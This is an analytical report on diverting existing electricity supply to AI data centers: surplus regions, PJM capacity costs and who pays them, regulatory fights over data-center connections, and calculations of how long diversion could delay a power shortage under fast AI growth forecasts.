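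Pakistan has gigawatts of power plants that its electricity system pays for whether or not they run. Solar panels on homes and factories have reduced demand for grid power, which leaves fewer customers to cover those payments. In May 2025 the government allocated 2,000 MW to bitcoin mining and AI data centers in a first phase, hoping to sell power from some of the idle capacity.

Those plants can run at night, so the surplus is more dependable than California's. But the plants need fuel, some of it imported from the Gulf, and weak local power lines cause blackouts even when the country has enough electricity. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to Pakistan, objected to a plan to sell miners power at reduced rates. The allocation only reserves electricity for future customers, and Pakistan's existing data centers use a tiny fraction of the 2,000 MW.

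AI's share of data-center use is rarely available by region, so the last two columns below generally cover all data centers. The figures for California's data centers and for every row from Scandinavia down are rough.

| Region | Surplus | Is it firm? | Data centers operating | Announced or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.4 GW on average in 2025, and more in 2026 | No | About 1 GW | Around 10 GW in one utility's pipeline |
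| Texas | 1.1 GW on average in 2025 | No | 5 GW on average | 165 GW of requests |
| Brazil | 4.2 GW on average in 2025 | No | 0.3 GW on average | 3.5 GW on average in 2030 |
| China, wasted output | About 14 GW on average in 2025 | No | 32 GW of capacity nationally | 28 GW more by 2030 |
| China, spare plants | Perhaps 125–400 GW in 2030 | Mostly | Same 32 GW | Same 28 GW |
| Northern Norway and Sweden | About 6 GW on average, now exported | Mostly | A few hundred MW, with mining | 230–520 MW near Narvik |
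| Iceland | Little or none | No longer | About 0.1 GW, with mining | Needs new supply |
| Quebec | Little left to allocate | No longer | A few hundred MW, with mining | Depends on government approval |
| Paraguay | Over 3 GW at the peak, and shrinking | Mostly | Several hundred MW, nearly all mining | Early plans |
| Gulf states | Large in winter | Not in summer | Several hundred MW | 5 GW at one campus |
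| Pakistan | Several GW | If fuel and lines allow | Very little | 2 GW allocated |

### What slows a move

Construction takes longest where there is no suitable hall. At Pecém, Omnia allows 18 months between starting site work and running the first computers, even though it began with land, permits and a customer. A developer also has to find engineers and electrical equipment in a region that may never have had a large data center. The biggest campuses in Latin America draw only 50–100 MW, according to Exame.

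The connection can take even longer. Regions with a lot of wind and solar power may have high-capacity lines leading out of them but weak local networks. ESS News reports that Brazil is raising the capacity of its lines from the north and northeast to the main cities from 18.5 GW to 23 GW by 2030. That will reduce waste, but it won't by itself connect a data center at Pecém, and it will leave less surplus electricity for the data center to use.

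Access to fiber limits the choice of remote sites more than distance does. Light travels about 200 km through fiber in a millisecond, so a server 5,000 km away adds around 50 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot user would barely notice that, but a person talking to a voice assistant or playing a game might. Training has no users waiting, but it requires moving very large files. A site with only one cable can also lose its connection when that cable is cut. Ceará has an advantage because several undersea cables land at Fortaleza, its capital.

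US chip controls can hold a project back even when it has electricity and a building. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each chip, with its share of the server, uses about 2 kW, so each approval covers roughly 70 MW of equipment. The Abu Dhabi campus would need dozens of approvals that size to use 5 GW.

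Rules on where data is held mostly affect services that handle personal or official information. European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and many governments and banks want their records kept in their own country. Norway and Iceland follow the EU's data-protection rules, which gives them an advantage over Pakistan or Paraguay in serving European customers. Training a model on public text faces fewer of these restrictions, so it can usually be done farther from customers than running the services that use the model.

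### The miners who left China in 2021

Bitcoin miners have shown how fast computing can move when forced to. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks provinces including Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan ordered mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the Bitcoin network's computing power fell from 44 percent that May to, officially, zero by July. The whole network was drawing around 15 GW, so the closures switched off roughly 6–7 GW in about two months.

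The network's total computing power fell by about half and was back to its old level by December. The US share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August. Some of this growth came from new machines, and a country's share also rises when miners elsewhere shut down, so these figures overstate how much equipment moved from China to the US. Some miners stayed in China and hid, and Cambridge later estimated the country's share at around a fifth of the network again.

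Miners soon had trouble getting electricity in the places they moved to. Many went to Kazakhstan, whose share of the network reached about 18 percent. Their demand contributed to power shortages that winter, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut them off. In the United States, thousands of machines sat in warehouses because sites with power had no room for them.

Companies can fly in AI chips as easily as mining machines, but installing them is harder. A typical mining machine weighs about 15 kg and draws 3 kW, whereas a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs more than a tonne and draws over 120 kW. A miner could fill an unfinished site a few containers at a time and start earning the same day, while an AI company has to wait for a specialized hall to be built, which is also why converting a mine is so slow.

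An AI data center also has more to lose from a bad location than a miner does. A miner who misjudged Kazakhstan could move the machines again, but the owner of a 1 GW AI site will want a long contract, backup and a stable government before shipping any equipment. The miners replaced 6–7 GW of lost load in about half a year, while the 300 MW at Pecém is due to take more than three years.

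## Who pays when AI takes existing supply, and who can refuse it?

PJM supplies 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., and data centers have added billions of dollars a year to what its customers pay for power plants. A large new load on a fixed set of plants raises the price for everyone. The increase matters little to AI companies because electricity is a small part of their costs. Regulators, governors and counties can delay new data centers, and several did in 2026, but PJM has no established right to turn them away.

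### How a new load raises other customers' bills

Because the most expensive plant running sets the wholesale price, a new load raises the price for existing customers too. Suppose a grid has 60 GW of load and its most expensive plant charges $30 per MWh. Adding 5 GW of load forces the operator to run plants that charge $36. In one hour, the new user pays $180,000 for its own power, and existing customers pay an extra $360,000, or $6 more for each of their 60,000 MWh. Customers with long fixed-price contracts avoid the increase until those contracts end. In the model by Johnson and colleagues, 75 GW of new load raised energy prices by only 4 percent nationwide.

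PJM's customers also pay plants to be available at the peak. PJM buys this capacity at auction, normally three years ahead, and pays every successful bidder the same price per megawatt per day. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for capacity largely according to how much electricity their customers use at the peak.

PJM's latest capacity auction price, $325 per MW-day, equals $13.54 per MWh for a user with constant load. That is about 1.4 percent of the $970 per MWh that an AI data center costs to run. At the same price, a home that draws 2.5 kW at the peak would pay about $25 a month for capacity, up from about $2 four auctions earlier.

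### PJM's capacity auctions

| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Value of capacity bought | Reserve margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

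These figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). They overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have separate contracts with them.

The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. PJM plans for a shortage on one day in ten years. Missing the requirement doesn't mean there will be blackouts, but PJM (2026) says it would have to operate with slimmer reserves and more risk. New load therefore affects customers partly through lower reliability, which doesn't appear on their bills.

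The price would have been much higher without the cap that PJM agreed with the governors of its states and FERC, the federal energy regulator. When PJM simulated the July auction without the cap, the price rose to about $555 and the total cost to $29.7 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more capacity, which shows how little spare capacity was on offer at any price. The simulation reuses bids made under the cap, so it can't show how many plants a lasting high price would attract. The cap covers four auctions, the last of which is due in December 2026.

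High prices have brought in few new plants so far. New plants and upgrades supplied just 525 MW in the July auction, down from 774 MW in the previous one. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes this to investors' reluctance to build while data-center growth and PJM's market reforms remain uncertain. Most of the extra money therefore goes to owners of existing plants.

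### How much of the increase comes from data centers?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion (38 percent) of the latest capacity auction's $16.4 billion total to data centers. For the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. These figures measure how much including existing and forecast data centers raised the total, which is much more than those data centers would pay for their own capacity.

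Subtracting the monitor's estimate for data centers leaves $34.2 billion over four auctions, or about $8.6 billion a year. That is still almost four times the 2024 figure, so data centers don't explain the whole increase. PJM also began giving many plants less credit for their capacity in the 2025 auction year, and some plants have retired.

The market monitor estimates that data centers added $10.48 per MWh to PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 percent of the total (Utility Dive, 2026). That estimate covers only capacity costs, and the monitor says data centers have also raised the cost of energy and transmission.

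The effect on household bills varies by state. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that New Jersey's utility board attributed increases of about $23–28 a month in June 2025 mainly to capacity prices. Maryland's consumer advocate expected monthly bills in 2026–27 to rise by $2.50 for customers of one utility and fall by $3.36 at another because of credits.

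Customers may also be paying for data centers that nobody will build. PJM has to buy capacity for the load it forecasts, and developers often propose more projects than they complete. Analysts quoted by Howland (2026) in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* said that by November utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that a planned purchase of 6,800 MW to fill the July shortfall might shrink to 630 MW. If the lower forecasts are right, much of the shortfall came from forecast demand for data centers that won't be running by 2028.

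### When a large load lowers bills

A new load can also reduce other customers' bills, because a utility spreads the fixed cost of its plants and wires over everything it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 TWh, so it has to recover $50 per MWh. A data center that buys another 2 TWh lowers that to about $42, if it pays the same rate as everyone else and the utility doesn't have to build anything.

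If serving the data center adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, the average returns to $50. The data center draws about 230 MW, so with a 15 percent reserve margin the utility needs about 260 MW more capacity. New gas plants at $2,500–3,000 per kilowatt, with a yearly charge of 10 percent of the construction cost, would cost $65–80 million a year. That leaves $20–35 million a year for new transmission lines before other customers pay more than they did before. A discount for the data center would leave less.

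In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices had generally risen less in states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. In North Dakota, demand rose by almost 40 percent, partly because of data centers, and the inflation-adjusted price fell. But data center developers choose places with cheap, plentiful power, which could explain part of the pattern. The period also ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

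When AI takes existing supply, customers' bills tend to fall where a regulated utility has spare plants and charges its average cost, but rise where capacity is scarce and customers pay a market price, because one more gigawatt of demand then raises the price of every gigawatt. The same bill can include a lower charge for local wires and a higher one for capacity.

A utility that builds for a data center recovers the cost over decades, so other customers may have to pay if the data center closes early or never opens. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's households, warned PJM that customers who can't leave their utility would bear these costs if AI companies suffered heavy losses.

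### Attempts to make data centers pay

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone pays the same auction price. He wants data centers to contract for their own new plants or buy capacity in separate auctions, under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then pay neither the higher price nor the cost of wrong forecasts.

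PJM instead proposed the backstop, a one-time purchase of new capacity. FERC accepted most of the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months, mainly because PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the cost, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The US Department of Energy then told FERC that large loads, "not American households", must fund the generation they need, as Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*.

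PJM's revised plan divides the cost among local utility areas according to how much their large loads grow after summer 2026. PJM would take bids in March 2027 and pay an average of up to $555 per MW-day for as long as 15 years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). This is closer to making data centers pay, but PJM would still bill the companies that supply each area. Whether households there share the cost will depend on state regulators and the suppliers' contracts.

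Delaying the reforms is expensive too. In November, the monitor warned that without them, customers could pay another $5–10 billion in data-center costs (Hall, 2026, *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms*).

### Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

An AI company can also buy power from an existing plant. In March 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a data-center campus beside Susquehanna, a 2,520 MW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that Talen Energy operates. The campus would take power straight from the plant, behind the meter, and could grow to 960 MW. In June, PJM asked FERC to let the campus draw 480 MW instead of the 300 MW already authorized.

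The large utilities Exelon and American Electric Power objected that Amazon would rely on the grid without paying its share, which could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. E&E News' *FERC delivers firm guidance on electricity to AI industry* recounts that others feared technology companies would take over major plants and leave less power for the public. In November 2024, FERC voted two to one to reject PJM's request for special terms because the majority found that PJM hadn't shown why this customer needed them. The dissenting chairman called the decision a setback for reliability and national security.

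Amazon later switched to a more traditional deal, according to Heatmap. In June 2025, Talen announced that it would sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW through 2042, four times the amount FERC had refused to allow behind the meter. Amazon's data centers will draw this power through the grid and pay transmission charges.

The new deal settles the dispute over transmission charges but doesn't add any electricity. Susquehanna already ran almost all the time, so it can't run more for Amazon. At full volume, Amazon will use about 17 TWh a year that used to go to other customers. Other plants have to replace that electricity, mostly by burning more gas and coal.

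The same is true at peak demand. Under PJM's formula for 2028, a constant load of 1,920 MW requires about 1,800 MW of dependable capacity, more than three times what new plants and upgrades added in the July auction. The rest of PJM would need about the same amount of replacement capacity whether the power came through the grid or straight from the reactor. A contract that reopens a closed nuclear plant is different because it adds supply, and so is one that keeps open a plant its owner would otherwise have shut.

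### FERC's rules for data centers at power plants

In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write general rules for data centers at power plants. A data center there will be able to choose ordinary grid service or one of three new kinds:

- Interim service lets it connect before grid upgrades are finished, but PJM can cut its supply until then.
- Firm contract service guarantees a fixed amount of grid power, which can be less than the site's full load.
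- Non-firm contract service provides grid power only when there is enough available.

A data center that gets most of its power from the plant next door could buy a small amount of grid service and avoid some expensive upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. But if the plant broke down, the data center would have to reduce its load or use its own backup. Analysts quoted by Utility Dive called FERC's order a "major victory" for owners of gas and nuclear plants.

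In June 2026 FERC also removed part of the advantage that sites like Amazon's would have had. PJM previously let customers subtract any amount of load served behind the meter when it calculated their transmission charges. FERC accepted a 50 MW threshold for this, citing risks to capacity and to other customers' bills, according to the National Law Review.

PJM filed terms for the three services in November 2026 and asked FERC to let them take effect in March 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The terms clarify how a data center can use an existing plant and what it must pay, but don't require it to replace the power it takes.

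### Who has the better claim to existing plants?

Households have a strong case against paying for extra capacity to serve data centers that exist only in forecasts. They didn't ask for it, and most can't avoid the charge. They have a weaker claim to keep the old price, because in competitive markets investors own the plants and bear the losses when power is cheap. Talen's main power business went bankrupt in 2022, and a long contract with Amazon now protects it from another slump in power prices.

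Factories pay more too, and many compete with producers elsewhere whose power costs haven't risen. A factory paying for 10 MW of capacity would owe about $8,800 a month at the 2024 auction price and $99,000 at the 2028 price. Some factories also cut their load at peaks. Customers who agree to do this provide about 5 percent of PJM's capacity, so driving them away could remove some of the flexibility that data centers depend on.

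AI companies can fairly reply that they use power steadily, while homes with air conditioning help create the peaks that make extra plants necessary. They also pay for capacity and often generate large tax revenues. But a steady load still adds to demand in the peak hour, and paying a high price for existing capacity doesn't by itself add any. Their case is much stronger if they pay for new plants or switch off when the grid is short of power.

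### Who can refuse a data center?

PJM has little power to refuse large loads. Its market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could deny service to those it can't supply reliably, but FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes grid reliability standards, also can't reject individual customers or order companies to build plants.

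PJM then proposed to connect large loads that didn't bring new capacity, on the condition that they accept power cuts before an emergency. FERC rejected this in October 2026 because it intruded on states' authority over retail service and seemed to discriminate against large loads, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* and Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). But FERC approved a registry of loads of 50 MW or more, which should at least improve the forecasts.

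Utilities generally have to serve customers in their territory, but they can make those customers wait. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023. Two years later, the state's regulators approved terms that make new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, evidently because many developers had asked for power they weren't sure they would use.

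States can go much further. New York's July 2026 moratorium blocks the data center planned for Massena East even though the site already has a grid connection. Texas followed in August with a pause that affects far more projects.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any more could connect. ERCOT had requests for 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, while its record peak load, set that July, was 91 GW. More than 1,800 projects were waiting, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

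The audit covers developers' power and water use, tax breaks, owners, and plans to limit noise and traffic. Developers who don't comply can't connect to the main Texas grid. The order excludes areas outside ERCOT and may exclude sites that make all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

ERCOT stopped a study meant to speed up connections for loads of 75 MW or more. It also said it wouldn't let new data centers or cryptocurrency mines switch on until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The pause therefore affects finished buildings as well as planned ones. Owners of mines already running have gained an advantage if ERCOT lets them convert to AI without a new approval. Developers without such a site have more reason to build their own generators instead of diverting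 existing supply.

ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, and the outcome was apparently still open in November. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. If the audit removes many speculative requests, the remaining developers may connect sooner.

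Local governments can refuse to permit data centers even when there is enough power. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data-center applications, DCD reported. Loudoun is at the center of the world's largest data-center market, so other counties may copy it.

Stopping new projects is easier than taking power back from a data center that is already open. Texas can disconnect large new loads in an emergency, and Kazakhstan cut off its bitcoin miners in 2022. But most of the measures above apply only to sites that haven't opened, so an AI company that connects before a moratorium is much safer than one still waiting to connect.

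### Can a government order power to AI?

Governments can move electricity from one user to another, as Yunnan did when it ordered smelters to cut their load. During the Second World War, the US government directed power from federal dams to aluminum smelters and to plutonium production at Hanford, Washington. A government that considered AI equally urgent could do something similar, especially if it owns the power plants.

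US law still allows some of this. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver power in an emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize contracts needed for national defense and allocate scarce supplies. In January 2001, the government used that act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a nearly bankrupt California utility. Using it to take power from factories or homes for a commercial data center would be a far bigger step, and the affected companies and states would probably sue.

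Recent US emergency orders have served the grid as a whole. In October 2026, during a warm spell when many plants were down for maintenance, the energy secretary gave PJM four days' authority to order specified power plants to run. PJM could also call on backup generators as a last resort before the most severe stage of an emergency. Many large backup generators are at data centers, so an order like this can use AI sites' generators to protect other customers.

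Other governments, including those of Pakistan and China, have reserved idle capacity for AI or steered data centers toward surplus power without taking it from a current user. The US government has pressed FERC to speed up large grid connections while insisting that households shouldn't pay for them. None of these measures requires a factory or a city to give up its supply for AI.

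## How much time does diversion buy a scenario of fast AI growth?

Existing US plants could carry about 50 GW of new load at most. Diverting that much power to AI would delay a power shortage by roughly eight months if AI's demand doubles every year and companies also build 50 GW of new supply for it every year. Operators couldn't divert that much quickly, but they could plausibly divert 15–35 GW within three years, which would delay the shortage by three to six months. Diversion would help more if construction is slower, and wouldn't help at all while chips are scarcer than power.

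### How long a one-time gain lasts

If AI draws A gigawatts now and its demand multiplies by g every year, it needs A × g^t gigawatts after t years. Suppose operators divert D gigawatts once and nobody builds anything. The power runs out when:

A × g^t = A + D

Dividing by A and taking logarithms gives the time it lasts:

t = ln(1 + D/A) ÷ ln g

AI capacity was about 30 GW at the end of 2025, after slightly more than doubling in a year. With A = 30 and g = 2, the formula gives these times:

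| Power diverted to AI | Amount | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All running US aluminum smelters | 1.3 GW | 3 weeks |
| All US bitcoin mines | 8 GW | 4 months |
| Idle hours of US plants, with deep cuts at peaks | 50 GW | 1.4 years |
| All the world's aluminum smelters | 115 GW | 2.3 years |
| All the world's electricity | 3,500 GW | 6.9 years |

Seven doublings turn 30 GW into 3,840 GW, which is more than the world's average electricity use. As long as demand doubles every year, diverting twice as much power allows at most one extra year of growth.

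The 50 GW row compares American headroom with world demand. If half of the 30 GW is in the United States, 50 GW would last American operators 2.1 years.

The 30 GW figure is also nearly a year old, and nobody has published an equally careful count since. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 84 percent more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. At that rate, AI would reach about 55 GW by the end of 2026. If it instead grew 2.2-fold again, it would reach about 65 GW. Diverting 50 GW would then cover only nine to thirteen more months of growth at the same rates.

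Growth may slow. Gartner's forecast for 2027 implies a rise of 47 percent, and DNV (2026), a Norwegian energy consultancy, expects exponential growth to become linear, though still steep. If demand grew 50 percent a year from 30 GW, 50 GW of diverted power would cover the increase for 2.4 years. Diverted power would last longer if growth were slower, but it would also be needed less.

### Adding new power plants

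Companies will keep building while operators divert. If they add B gigawatts of supply for AI every year, power runs short when:

A × g^t = A + D + B × t

This equation has no simple solution, but the crossing can be found by trial and error. With A = 30, g = 2 and an assumed B of 50, supply stays ahead of demand for 2.25 years without any diversion. Diverting 50 GW delays the crossing by about eight months, to 2.9 years.

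The gain is smaller than the 1.4 years in the first calculation because construction delays the shortage until AI is much bigger. After 2.25 years, AI draws over 140 GW and its demand grows by almost 100 GW a year, twice what companies are building. Each diverted gigawatt then delays the shortage by about a week.

The table below gives the years until a shortage, without diversion and with 50 GW diverted. The row for 2.2-fold growth uses the latest measured values, starting at 29.6 GW.

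| Yearly growth in demand | No construction | 25 GW a year | 50 GW a year | 100 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0 → 2.4 | 3.2 → 4.6 | 5.9 → 6.4 | 8.3 → 8.5 |
| 2-fold | 0 → 1.4 | 0.5 → 2.2 | 2.25 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| 2.2-fold | 0 → 1.3 | 0.2 → 1.8 | 1.7 → 2.4 | 3.1 → 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 0 → 0.9 | 0 → 1.2 | 0.7 → 1.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Diversion buys the most time when construction almost keeps up with demand. If demand doubles and companies build 25 GW a year, for example, diversion buys about 20 months. The result also depends on the starting point. With 60 GW at the end of 2026, doubling demand and 50 GW of construction a year, diversion delays the shortage from six months out to 20 months out.

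A build rate of 50 GW a year for AI alone looks generous. RAND, a US research organization, estimates that the 300 GW of capacity planned in the United States by 2030 will yield only about 82 GW of net available power, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*. That is about 16 GW a year over five years, and AI won't get all of it. The rest of the world would have to add at least twice as much as the United States for AI to get 50 GW a year.

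During a shortage, AI can still grow, but only as fast as companies can build new generation. With 50 GW of diversion and 50 GW a year of construction, AI hits the limit at about 225 GW and then grows by 22 percent in the next year instead of doubling. From then on, diversion keeps AI D/B years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Here that is one year, so AI would reach 300 GW after 4.4 years instead of 5.4.

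### What each route could deliver in one year and in three

In the equations, all diverted power arrives at once, but operators first have to sign contracts, convert sites and build data centers. The ranges below are judgments based on signed deals, construction times and the headroom studies.

| Route | Within one year | Within three years | Can it be added to the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running smelters outside China | None | 0–1 GW | Yes |
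| Closed smelter sites | 0.5 GW of connections | 0.9 GW of connections | No, other plants must supply the energy |
| US bitcoin mines | About 1 GW | 3–5 GW | Partly, since many mines switch off at peaks |
| Idle hours of US plants | Up to 8 GW | 10–25 GW | Yes, but only once |
| Contracts with running nuclear plants | Part of 1.9 GW | 1.9 GW | No, other plants must replace the power |
| Postponed coal closures | Part of 37 GW | Part of 37 GW | No, headroom estimates already count these plants |
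| Surplus regions outside China | Under 0.5 GW | 1–3 GW | Yes |
| Total without double counting | 1–10 GW | 15–35 GW | |

The upper figures for idle hours are based on how fast developers build data centers. In EPRI's medium projection, US data-center load grows by 49 GW over six years, or about 8 GW a year. At that rate, new sites could not use 50 GW of headroom within three years, even if every local line could carry the power.

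The total excludes China because chips limit its data centers more than electricity does. If China adds 28 GW of data centers in the five years to 2030, as forecast, about 17 GW would open within three years. That figure includes data centers for ordinary computing, and new power plants would supply much of the electricity.

In *Navigating US Data Center Energy Demand*, Levitt and Giuffre report that since the start of 2023, owners have delayed the retirement of over 37 GW of US coal plants or avoided it by planning to convert them to gas. They also estimate that the country has about 70 GW of excess generating capacity in the hours when supply is tightest. They calculate that 85 GW of data centers needs about 100 GW of capacity. At that ratio, 70 GW could supply about 60 GW of data centers without any cuts.

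That is far more than the 10 GW that Johnson and colleagues fit in without curtailment, mainly because they assumed that no region had reserves to spare. But Levitt and Giuffre don't expect data centers to get the full benefit, because of where developers want to build and what local lines can carry. The estimate is a good reason to think that three-year diversion could exceed the low end of its range, but a weaker reason to expect it to exceed the high end.

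RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could make 92–297 GW available in the United States by 2030, mostly from new generation. The part closest to diversion is the 11–106 GW from backup generators, on-site generation and demand response. That range is wide because it depends on how many owners take part. This estimate overlaps with the idle-hours row, since the same equipment lets a data center stop drawing from the grid when demand peaks. RAND expects at most about 7 GW from better use of existing transmission lines.

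Diverting 15–35 GW evenly over three years is equivalent to building an extra 5–12 GW a year. If demand doubles every year and other construction adds 50 GW a year, diversion delays the start of the shortage from 2.25 years to between 2.5 and 2.7 years from now. If other construction adds 25 GW a year, diversion delays the shortage by six to twelve months, but it still begins within the first year and a half.

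### Would chips or data centers run short first?

Diverted power is useful only if there are chips to run on it. AI chips sold in 2025 added about 16 GW of power demand, so for demand to keep doubling, the industry has to sell about 30 GW of chips in 2026 and 60 GW in 2027.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected slower growth. He forecast that advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory would limit growth in chip output to 1.65-fold a year through 2027. If chip sales, measured in gigawatts, grow at that rate, AI reaches about 56 GW at the end of 2026, 100 GW at the end of 2027 and 172 GW at the end of 2028.

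With 50 GW of new supply a year, AI would have 180 GW of power by the end of 2028, so chips would run short before power did, and diversion would power no extra computing until 2029. With 25 GW a year, supply would barely keep up in 2026 and would fall 20 GW short by the end of 2027, but diverting 50 GW would postpone the shortage until the summer of 2028. Whether diversion matters in the next two years therefore depends on whether the build rate is closer to 25 or 50 GW a year, and the American figures suggest it is closer to 25.

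Dean also expected the supply of silicon wafers to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Construction would then catch up more easily. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* instead identifies power as the most serious constraint. It calculates that generative AI would need 15–50 percent of the capacity of TSMC, the main maker of AI chips, in 2030.

Delays in data-center construction could also limit AI growth before a power shortage does. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50–60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. Data centers that run on diverted power still need buildings, cooling and transformers, and an investment memo, Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), puts the wait for a transformer at over three years. Old smelters and bitcoin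 mines already have substations, but new sites that use a grid's spare off-peak capacity don't.

### What published scenarios assume about existing supply

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster's power demand would grow tenfold every two years, from about 1 GW in 2026 to 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. Running a 100 GW cluster for a year would take 876 TWh, over a fifth of US annual electricity production. He roughly estimated that all AI worldwide would use the equivalent of 5 percent of US production in 2026, 20 percent in 2028 and 100 percent in 2030.

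Aschenbrenner gave existing supply almost no role. He wrote that "there simply isn't much spare capacity" and that most power is committed under long contracts. In an aside, he wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminum producers for their power contracts, and cited the Alouette smelter in Quebec, which draws up to 930 MW. The 2030 cluster would need as much power as 108 smelters that size, or nearly all the power the world's smelters use.

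Aschenbrenner's timeline for demand has held up well so far. The largest AI site passed 1 GW in 2026, and Gartner puts electricity use by AI servers that year at 175 TWh, equal to about 4 percent of US production, not counting cooling. His expectations for supply have been less accurate. He expected new gas plants to take about two years and cost under $1,000 per kilowatt. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that waits for large turbines have reached six years and new gas plants now cost $2,500–3,000 per kilowatt.

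Dean's forecast supplies the computing figures for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Using a model in which power never limits growth, he projected that AI would need 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027. About 50 GW of the 2027 total would be in the United States, or about 3.5 percent of US generating capacity. That percentage makes the load look easier to serve than it is, because the country already needs much of its capacity at peak demand.

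By the end of 2025, AI already had almost twice the power Dean projected for that year. He projected 18 million H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million made and 16 million running. But he allowed about 750 watts for each H100 equivalent added that year, and Epoch AI's figures work out to nearly 1,500. (Epoch AI assumes every chip runs at full power, so the true gap is smaller.) If the gap persists, the 62 GW in the scenario becomes about 120 GW.

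In January 2025, a RAND study by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim projected that AI would need 10 GW more power that year, and a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Chip sales actually added about 16 GW in 2025. The study put the 2025 total at about 21 GW, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It calculates the power that chips would need if growth in chip supply continued, so the amount of existing electricity supply doesn't affect the result. Later that year, RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands, Start with Maximizing the* (2025) warned that AI alone might need more than the US grid's net capacity by 2030, and recommended using the existing grid more fully first.

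| Projection | AI power | Yearly growth | How long 50 GW would last from then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2028 | 97 GW | 2.2-fold | 6 months |
| Aschenbrenner, 2030 | 485 GW | 2.2-fold | 6 weeks |
| *AI 2027*, end of 2027 | 62 GW | 2.1-fold | 9 months |
| RAND, 2027 | 68 GW | 1.7-fold | 13 months |
| RAND, 2030 | 327 GW | 1.7-fold | 3 months |
| CSIS, US generative AI in 2030 | 84 GW | 1.7-fold | 11 months |

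These times don't count new construction. On RAND's growth path, the same 50 GW would cover more than a year of growth in AI power demand in 2027, but only about three months of it in 2030.

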